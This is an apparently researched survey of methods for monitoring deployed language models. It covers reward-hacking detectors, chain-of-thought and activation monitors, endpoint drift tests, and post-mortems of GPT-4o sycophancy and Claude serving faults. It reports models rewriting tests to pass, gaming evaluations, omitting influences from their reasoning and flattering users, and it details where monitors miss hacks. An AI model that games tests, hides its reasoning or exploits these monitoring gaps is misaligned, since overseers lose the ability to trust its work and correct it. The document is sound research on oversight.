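| Reward tampering | 334 | 99% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 58% |
| Style gaming | 2,261 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% | 66% |
| Deception | 407 | 91% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Evaluation gaming | 1,976 | 91% | 92% | 87% | 79% | 86% |
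| Environment exploitation | 43 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 54% | 79% |

The near-perfect results for reward tampering come from a single dataset, Countdown-Code, in which a model plays an arithmetic game and can rewrite the test that checks its solution. A judge that recognises this one kind of edit will do well but might miss other kinds of tampering. The four stronger judges did worst on environment exploitation, though 43 transcripts are too few for a reliable estimate.

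### A million transcripts

Half of the RH-Detect transcripts contain hacks, but hacks are probably much rarer in most real use. Suppose that a node reads a million transcripts, of which 1,000 contain a hack. Assume that it catches 90% of them, close to the 89% that Gemini's published results imply, and has Gemini's false positive rate of 2.2%. Then it raises

1,000 × 0.90 = 900 correct alarms and

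999,000 × 0.022 = 21,978 false alarms.

Its precision is 3.9%, because only 900 of its 22,878 alarms are correct. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. GPT-5 Nano's false positive rate of 35.3% would produce more than 350,000 false alarms, and only about 1 alarm in 400 would be correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. RH-Detect is too small to confirm such a low rate. It has about 2,450 honest transcripts, so even if a judge flagged none of them, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate would be 0.12%.

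A second judge could check the alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, about 810 correct alarms and 480 false ones would remain, for a precision of 63%. But two language models will often flag the same honest transcripts, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

The number of alarms can be informative even when most of them are wrong. If the share of hacks rose from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number of alarms in 10,000 transcripts would rise from 229 to 308. This increase is more than 5 sigma if the transcripts are independent, so a node that compares windows would detect it. However, a rise in the false positive rate from 2.2% to 3.0% would have the same effect, and new kinds of task could easily cause that. The engineers would still have to read a sample of the alarms to find out which rate had risen.

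### Actions with and without reasoning

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared monitors that read only a coding agent's actions with monitors that also read its written reasoning. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the monitors that read reasoning detected hacks substantially better, and a weaker general-purpose model could successfully monitor a stronger reasoning model.

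An agent's reasoning can show why it took an action. If an agent edits a test, it may be fixing a broken test or trying to get an easy pass. If its reasoning includes a sentence such as "I can't fix the bug, so I'll change the test", the motive is clear. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that reasoning can also expose a failed attempt at reward hacking when the final code and the list of actions look acceptable.

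*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison. It covers 3,632 hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 331 command-line tasks, such as configuring a service or training a model. GPT-5.4 scored each transcript for suspiciousness, with and without the agent's commentary. It also scored 2,352 legitimate runs for comparison. The last column below assumes that 1 transcript in 1,000 contains a hack.

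| What the monitor reads | AUROC | Hacks caught at a 5% false positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, their results and the agent's commentary | 0.97 | 82% | 1.6% |
| Actions and their results | 0.92 | 44% | 0.9% |

The AUROC falls by only 0.05, but the monitor catches about half as many hacks. Engineers choosing a monitor should therefore check how many hacks it catches at a false positive rate they can accept. The drop in AUROC depends on the agent. Without commentary, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.88 for hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 0.98 to 0.95 for hacks by GPT-5.4, which was judging its own transcripts.

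The legitimate runs have exactly the same average score in both versions, which suggests that Bercovich and colleagues removed the commentary only from the hacks. A deployed monitor without access to reasoning would lack it for legitimate runs too, which might raise or lower their scores. Losing the reasoning could therefore hurt detection more or less than the table suggests.

In RH-Detect, the effect of removing the agent's reasoning from the transcripts varied by judge. On a set of 800 transcripts, it lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 and left GPT-5 Nano's unchanged at 0.816. On a larger set, it raised the AUROC of Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller judge, from 0.779 to 0.849. Perhaps the small model handled the extra text poorly, or accepted the agent's explanations too readily.

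Judges that received only the task and the reasoning did poorly, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.66. Many of the answers probably had no separately marked reasoning, so this doesn't prove that reasoning contains little information.

Quan and colleagues also had a judge quote the most suspicious passages, then score only those. Qwen 3.5 Flash still reached 0.958 when it chose the passages itself, but fell to 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose them. A developer who uses a weak model to select the evidence to save money may therefore lose much of the benefit of a strong judge.

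*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitoring the models' reasoning has a large advantage outside coding as well. The models it tested pass text through the same layers several times before they answer. In several examples where a cue in the prompt had influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned the cue but the final answer did not. A node that receives only what users receive would miss the cue's influence.

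### How far the reasoning can be relied on

Reasoning helps a monitor only if the model writes down the relevant part. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires that whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the written reasoning contain the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. A model may instead write illegible reasoning or omit the relevant thought. It may also plan a safe answer and then give a harmful one, which a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss.

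Some researchers have argued that omissions occur mainly when a model doesn't need written reasoning. It may already have an answer and write only a justification for it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using answers that the model had a less than 1% probability of giving without reasoning first.

The experiments tested for hidden influences by removing one fact from the prompt and measuring how often the answer changed. Suppose a model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of attempts when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of the correct answers given with that information depended on it. If the reasoning mentions the influence of sex in only 2% of all the correct answers given with that information, it leaves out the influence in at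 least nine-tenths of the answers that depended on it.

On a difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of such correct answers, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The method gives only a minimum share for a group of answers and can't show which individual answers depended on the fact.

A doctor may have good reason to consider a patient's sex, so these omissions aren't evidence of misconduct. But a bias monitor would face the same problem if a model's hiring decisions depended on an applicant's sex. Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes more reliable when a behaviour takes many consecutive steps of thought. If they are right, a monitor is more likely to catch a complicated plan to defeat a test suite than a slight preference that affects an answer.

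This could also explain why *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Baker and colleagues. The models in the 2026 experiment had learned from flawed rewards. They hacked at least 59% of the time on coding tasks, and at least 93% of the time on tasks where the flaw concerned the length of the answer or the verdict of a language model acting as judge. A model hardly needs a plan to adjust the length of an answer, and monitors that read the models' reasoning scored only 0.34 at best on a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity and runs from 0 to 1.

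A stronger monitor improved the scores by only about 0.1 on average. Monitors did better when the reasoning included a draft of the solution, because they could check the draft against the task even though the reasoning never stated an intent to reward hack.

A good result for one model may not apply to another. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers taught a model a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. They tested it on ImpossibleBench, where the tests for each coding task contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating. Three Claude models acted as monitors, with thresholds that gave a 2% false positive rate.

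On short programming problems, all three monitors caught most hacks, except that the smallest missed more when it couldn't read the reasoning. On tasks from larger software projects, all three caught fewer hacks by the models that had learned the rules than by one that had not. The researchers think the rule-trained models tended to hack on tasks where hacks are harder to recognise. Developers who change how they train a model should therefore measure the monitor's catch rate again, even if the monitor and its threshold stay the same.

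### Reading activations

Anyone with access to a model's internals can monitor its activations, the numbers the network calculates as it processes each token. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built such a monitor for three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families.

The researchers trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then recorded both versions' activations in the last four layers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes data with a few active features out of many, converted these activations into about 8,000 features per layer. A simple classifier then learned to distinguish the two versions from a condensed form of the features. The monitor gave each token a probability of hacking in each layer, averaged these probabilities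 over the tokens and layers, and raised an alarm if the average was 0.5 or above.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on new model versions whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. GPT-4o labelled which answers were hacks, and the monitor's F1 scores against those labels ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The monitor had never been trained on a version with mixed data, so these scores are encouraging evidence that it can transfer to related models.

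The signal could appear before the final answer. In Llama it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. A monitor that reads activations could therefore stop some answers before a user receives any text, which a judge that reads only completed transcripts can't do.

The experiment doesn't show that activations reveal more than text does. GPT-4o's reading of the answers served as the ground truth, so a real hack that the monitor caught but GPT-4o missed would count as a false positive. The classifier also learned to distinguish two versions of a model, rather than honest and dishonest answers by the same model, so it may partly have learned to recognise traces of the training. The paper gives no false positive rate for mixed traffic, so an engineer can't repeat the calculation for a million transcripts.

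*hacktrace*, which describes another activation monitor for coding, notes that research on similar classifiers raises doubts about whether they still work when the agent changes. These monitors are also limited to those who can record a model's activations, which includes its developer and anyone who runs an open model, but not a node that receives only the outputs of a commercial service.

### Staged and spontaneous hacks

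Most of these experiments use hacks that researchers induced. Bercovich and colleagues added an instruction to look for ways to pass the checks without solving the task as intended. Wilhelm and colleagues trained their models on examples of hacking. Of the six datasets in RH-Detect's main experiment, only Countdown-Code consists entirely of behaviour that nobody asked for, and it supplies about 6.5% of the hacks. MALT contains both requested and unrequested behaviour.

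Staged hacks are useful because spontaneous ones may be rare, and it can be hard to tell whether an agent cheated or made a mistake. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) inserts a hacking command into the transcript of a real AI research project, so the researchers know which command is wrong. Across 169 transcripts, the best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 score of only 65% for identifying the hacking commands, so a reviewer who trusted it would often read the wrong part of the transcript.

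Telling agents to cheat may make a monitor look better than it is, because the agents may discuss the instruction openly and the monitor could respond to that discussion instead of the cheating. *Terminal Wrench* includes 1,216 runs in which agents were told to look for a hack but solved the task legitimately. These runs could be used to check for this problem, since a monitor that flags them is reacting to something other than cheating. Bercovich and colleagues left them out of their monitoring test and used only runs without the instruction as honest examples.

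But staged hacks aren't always easier to detect. The judges in RH-Detect did much worse on the staged hacks in TRACE than on the spontaneous ones in Countdown-Code. Differences between the datasets could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that spontaneous hacks are easier to detect. The fairest comparison would use both kinds of hack by the same model on the same tasks.

Training a monitor on one collection of hacks can also make it worse at finding others. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but it fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of short tasks with openly exploitable scoring rules. Training also made the monitor much more confident in some of its mistakes.

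Developers could get better evidence by giving the model they intend to deploy a set of impossible tasks like those in ImpossibleBench, without suggesting that it cheat. Every pass would then be a hack that the model chose for itself, so its label would not be in dispute. The sample of hacks might be small, however. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the original model hacked only 3% of the short problems, which would give about 30 hacks in 1,000 tasks. If a monitor caught 27 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 73% to 98%. The developers would also need thousands of honest transcripts from ordinary work to measure the false positive rate.

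## Outside tests of whether deployed models have changed

A developer can read a model's transcripts and activations, but an outsider can usually only send prompts and read the answers. Several research groups have tested commercial models this way, which is the closest existing practice to an independent monitoring node. They test endpoints, which are addresses on a company's servers where customers' programs send prompts for one model.

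A company may change the model behind an endpoint without telling anyone. It can save money by quantizing the model (storing its parameters with fewer bits) or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that customers may then be using a different model from the one described in the compliance documents.

### How Model Equality Testing works

In *Model Equality Testing*, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University test whether an endpoint gives the same distribution of answers as the original model. They focus on models whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, because a tester can then run the original independently.

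The tester starts with 25 prompts to continue short passages from Wikipedia. The original and the endpoint each answer every prompt about ten times, for a total of 250 answers per side. Each answer has at most 50 tokens.

The tester then compares answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. If each word is one token, "The bank was founded in 1972" and "The bank was opened in 1972" match in five of six positions. The tester uses these counts to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two batches.

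To set the threshold, the tester draws both batches from the original model, calculates the MMD, and repeats this 1,000 times. This simulates the results when nothing has changed, and the threshold is the value that only 5% of them exceed. Unlike the 3-sigma rule, this method doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the weights are secret, the tester can use the endpoint's earlier answers as the baseline and set the threshold with a permutation test on the old and new answers.

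The Stanford researchers tried the test on five models that they had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern identifying it as machine-written). The median power, the probability of an alarm when the model has changed, was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from full precision to 16 bits. The test always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it missed about a quarter of the swaps between some closely related Llama models.

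### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each audit. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit original in at least half of ten repeated tests, each with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. They flagged eleven endpoints, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

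All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. For a prompt about a book of film interviews, all three published examples from Perplexity gave the same publisher and year, while the original's answers varied. A lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, would have this effect, and a change to the model might too. The test can't distinguish between them.

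Passing is also weak evidence that the model is the original. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, but all its endpoints passed, perhaps because the effect was too small to detect. (The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.) *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5, and warns that a pass doesn't certify that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

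### Cheaper checks and 37 suspected changes

Continuous monitoring requires a cheaper test, and Chauvin and colleagues (2025) built one using their one-letter prompt. It compares the average log probability of each possible next token in two batches of replies. At GPT-4.1's prices, one comparison with ten samples per batch costs about $0.0003, against $0.33 for Model Equality Testing. It also detected small changes better, with an AUROC of 0.915 compared with 0.670 on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models.

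Most endpoints don't return probabilities. For these, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. To find them, they send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and shift the mix of answers. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best test that uses only text. Finding the prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial endpoints.

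Frequent checks bring back the problem of false alarms. In an experiment in *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test run at the 5% level after every observation raised a false alarm in 67% to 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, while an e-process did so in about 3%.

Chauvin and colleagues used a far stricter threshold when they monitored 189 endpoints hourly for over four months in 2025. They compared each day's answers with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 sigma above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes at seven companies. Comparing neighbouring days makes sense for finding sudden changes, but it could miss gradual ones, as could the rolling baseline in rlwatch.

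No company confirmed any of the changes. The researchers contacted four: xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate the precision of these alarms. One alarm, at Chutes, probably reflected a superficial change in how the system converts tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

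### Honest differences between companies

Two companies can honestly serve the same model and still give different distributions of answers, because they may use different temperatures, repetition penalties or hidden instructions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) finds enough of this variation to defeat tests that identify a model by its output distribution.

Even a missing space can cause an alarm. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, applied a version of the Stanford test to a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it raised an alarm in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every later character by one position, so the test, which compares answers position by position, found few matches. After the researchers restored the space, the test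 raised an alarm in 21% of trials.

Zhu and colleagues propose a test that is less sensitive to formatting. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, they get one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the original model. They score every answer by how highly the original model ranks its tokens, then find the endpoint answer's position among the other 100. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely. Sending each prompt to the endpoint only once makes the test look like normal traffic, so it is harder for a dishonest company to recognise the test and answer with the genuine model.

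This test is good at detecting hidden instructions that tell a model to ignore its safety rules, which is probably the most relevant result for an alignment monitor, but it nearly always misses 8-bit quantization. The Stanford test also detected quantization poorly in a later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Its power was below 20% for smaller models, even when every answer came from the quantized version. For larger models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. This is hard to reconcile with the original results, since Cai and colleagues used the same kind of prompts and the same length of answer. The 77.4% figure is probably optimistic for subtle changes.

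*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for differences between legitimate configurations of the same model. Its test scores, in standard deviations, how surprising each answer would be if the original model had written it. It then finds the temperature at which the average score is closest to zero, which removes differences that affect all the answers alike, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the tester runs the original model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each exceeds in only 5% of simulated audits, and uses the highest.

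The table compares the four tests with the clearest figures on cost or errors. Each was tried on different model changes, so their detection figures aren't directly comparable.

| Test | What the tester needs | Cost | False alarm rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Equality Testing* | Original weights or earlier answers | Under $1 per audit | Set at 5%; 8% to 14% when Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on another chip | Median of 77% for quantized or watermarked models |
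| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Token probabilities | $0.0003 per comparison | Unknown for live endpoints | AUROC of 0.915 for small changes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Original weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | 6% to 9% for the same model on another chip | Average of 86% to 90% for hidden harmful instructions, 5% to 13% for 8-bit quantization |
| *API-TAIL* | Original weights | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | At most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases when a substitute gives 10% of answers |

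Making a test tolerate legitimate differences in how a model is served reduces its sensitivity. When TokenRhythm calibrated the Stanford test and Zhu and colleagues' test on the same legitimate configurations, neither detected a substitute that gave 10% of the answers. TokenRhythm adapted both tests itself, so their inventors might have got better results. With ordinary user settings, TokenRhythm's own test caught only 7% of cases in which a quarter of the answers came from the previous version of Qwen, as served by Qwen's developer.

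A monitoring network would have to keep some of its prompts secret. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* recommends publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a private set that changes over time. Keeping prompts private would be difficult for a network that sells licences to anyone, as 0G does, because a company under test could buy a licence, read the private prompts as they reached its node and prepare good answers. Cai and colleagues prefer sealed hardware that proves which model is running. In their test it reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy load, but the company has to agree to use it.

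### What an alarm leaves open

A correct alarm shows that the distribution of answers has changed, but not why. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test meant to detect only the substitution of one model for another. It flagged 78% of cases with a different model and 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which only the setting for how much the model reasons before answering had changed.

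The size of the change also doesn't reliably show whether the answers got worse. On programming tasks, the Stanford researchers found that the MMD between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs had a high MMD simply because they gave different wrong answers.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A 2023 dispute shows how easily people can mistake a change for a decline. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the study, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June.

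Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. Without doing any arithmetic, a model would score 100% on such a test if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite" (not prime). Their article in AI Snake Oil, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, reported that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) relates that the decline disappeared when they tested 500 composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the study gave no evidence of lost ability.

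In the current version of the study, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites, Chen, Zaharia and Zou report that the March version of GPT-4 classified most numbers of both kinds correctly. This contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Chen and colleagues also found that instructions to reason step by step had different effects in March and June. Some real decline on this task is therefore possible, but the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% isn't good evidence for it. A model that could no longer recognise primes and guessed at random would still have been right half the time, so a score of 2.4% shows a strong preference for one answer.

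The difference between habit and ability may matter little to customers. One reader commented on the newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that users see only the outputs, so the product has become less useful to them if their old prompts stop working. Engineers at a shop whose software depends on GPT-4's answers would want an alarm in either case, though they would respond differently because a new prompt might restore a lost habit but not a lost ability.

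The same study is also a poor example of a secret update because, as Chauvin and colleagues (2025) point out, it compared versions that were openly different. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites the study's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, but describes the drop as happening without a version change. The measure also has a weakness like that of the prime test, since a reply with working code could fail if it included a sentence of explanation that the computer tried to run.

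### Shorter answers in December

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. OpenAI replied that this wasn't intentional and that it was looking into a fix, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. One theory was that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the theory by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times. The system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) set the date in either May or December. According to his results, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the average answer length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers for each month. The December answers were about 5% shorter (p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

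That is strong evidence against chance, but the effect is small. The p-value implies that the lengths of individual answers have a standard deviation of about 630. If the lengths were roughly normal, a random May answer would be longer than a random December one only about 59% of the time.

SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result and thought the difference too small for users to notice. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* adds his objection that Lynch's t-test assumes the answer lengths are normally distributed, when they aren't. This objection is probably not decisive, because averages of 477 answers are close to normal unless a few answers are extremely long. The failed replication is more serious, but a replication would need about 140 answers per month for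 an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so a smaller replication could easily miss it.

Lynch changed the prompt, not the model, so even a real effect wouldn't show that the model had changed, and shorter code isn't necessarily worse. A monitoring node that includes today's date in its test prompts could therefore report drift when only the date has changed. The node can keep the date in its own prompts fixed, but it can't control a date that the company adds in hidden instructions.

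## Three changes in deployed models that developers explained afterwards

Outsiders can show that a model's answers have changed, but usually only the developer can find out why. After users complained in public, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed explanations of three such changes in their own models: a ChatGPT update that flattered users, a group of faults that degraded Claude's answers, and a growing habit of mentioning goblins. These cases exclude changes that nobody noticed or that a company preferred not to discuss, so they can't show how often deployed models drift. They are more useful for learning what the developers measured and why those measurements gave so little warning.

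### GPT-4o and flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is the usual name for this tendency to please people at the expense of honest advice.

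The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

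Small changes can easily add up to make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.30 points above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.12 points towards flattery. Any two of the changes leave the honest reply 0.06 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.06 points ahead, and training starts to favour it.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities, personality and safety, and experts spent time talking to it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify the problem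 as sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the experts' doubts and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs-up ratings were now part of both the training reward and the test. Over-optimising the reward could therefore improve the test result too.

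Controlled experiments support this explanation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reviews experiments with 2,405 participants in which validating advice made people less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. In another reviewed experiment, researchers trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their scores on standard benchmarks held up. OpenAI's automated test results may have looked normal for the same reason.

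Users noticed within days, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI watched the early usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began. That is quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

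The problem may also have predated the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received many puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had. The late April update can't have caused those emails. If earlier versions were already too agreeable, a baseline recorded in March would have included part of the problem.

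An alarm for falling user ratings would probably not have gone off. To catch the update, a monitor needed to measure unwarranted agreement directly. An engineer could write 200 probe prompts in which a user describes a bad plan or a false belief, and count how many replies endorse it. Suppose the accepted version endorses 20 of the 200. Sigma is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.2, so the 3-sigma threshold is 33 replies. If an update doubled the true rate to 20%, a single run before the launch would raise an alarm about 90% of the time. These rates are invented because OpenAI did not publish any.

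Replies are harder to judge than to count because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a reply can contain stock praise and still reject a false claim. Someone has to decide what kind of reply each situation warrants. The probes should also include long personal conversations with memory switched on. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and admits that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

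Developers now publish measurements of this kind. In an automated audit by Anthropic, cited by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a sycophancy scale from 1 to 10, and its predecessor Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Each model went through about 4,000 test investigations. If the scores were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the difference of 0.17 points would be 7.6 standard errors, though a user might not notice it.

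Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model's flattery conflicted with OpenAI's Model Spec, whether or not it came from a goal.

### Three faults in serving Claude

The GPT-4o update changed the model itself, but Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025 because of faults in the systems that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in time.

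| Fault | Effect | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 to 18 September, as the fix reached each platform |
| Wrong server settings | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, and obvious errors in code | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler error | Wrong choices of the next token | 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

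The misdirected requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected. On Amazon's platform, the share of misdirected requests never exceeded 0.18%.

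The compiler error was the hardest to pin down. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes excluded from selection. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method occasionally returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so a daily probe sent to a quiet test server might never have triggered the fault.

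Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It admits that the evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude wrote a stray Thai word into some code and needed three more attempts to remove it, the user would see all four attempts, but a test that checks only whether the finished program works would still give Claude full marks.

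Anthropic also blames its reliance on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows how much the noise matters. Suppose Sonnet 4 solves 80% of test tasks, but only 70% when the request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls by 0.08 percentage points. Even with an exact baseline, that drop would equal 3 sigma only in a test with

(3 × 0.40/0.0008)² = 2,250,000 tasks,

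where 0.40 is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result. With 16% affected, the average falls by 1.6 points and 5,625 tasks are enough. Outside tests would have had the same difficulty. A batch of 250 answers, the size used in *Model Equality Testing*, would have contained about two from the wrong servers.

### Why the complaints were confusing

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. It confirmed two of the faults on 9 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped isolate them. By then the routing fault had lasted about a month.

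"Sticky" routing was one reason for the confusion. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation would probably go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each have a conversation of 20 messages, and 0.8% of the messages, or 160, go to the wrong server. If each message were routed independently at random, about 148 people would get at least one worse answer, and hardly anyone would get more than two. If routing were completely sticky, 8 people would get 20 worse answers each and the other 992 would notice nothing. Those 8 would be angry, but most people who read their complaints would reply that Claude was working well.

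The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples. A monitor can partly overcome this limit, because a program can count unexpected characters without anybody reading the conversation.

Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the routing change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. Comparing a graph of complaints with a dated list of changes might have helped it do so sooner. This method also produces false alarms, because a company that changes its systems several times a day will find a change near almost every spike.

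The best quantity to watch for the routing fault was the number of short requests reaching the long-conversation servers, which can be counted without evaluating Claude's answers. It should have been close to zero and would have risen on the first day. Without that count, Anthropic could have compared the two kinds of server. Under the assumptions above, about 330 tasks on each would be enough for a 10-point gap to equal 3 sigma, far fewer than the 2.25 million needed when the affected requests are mixed in with the rest.

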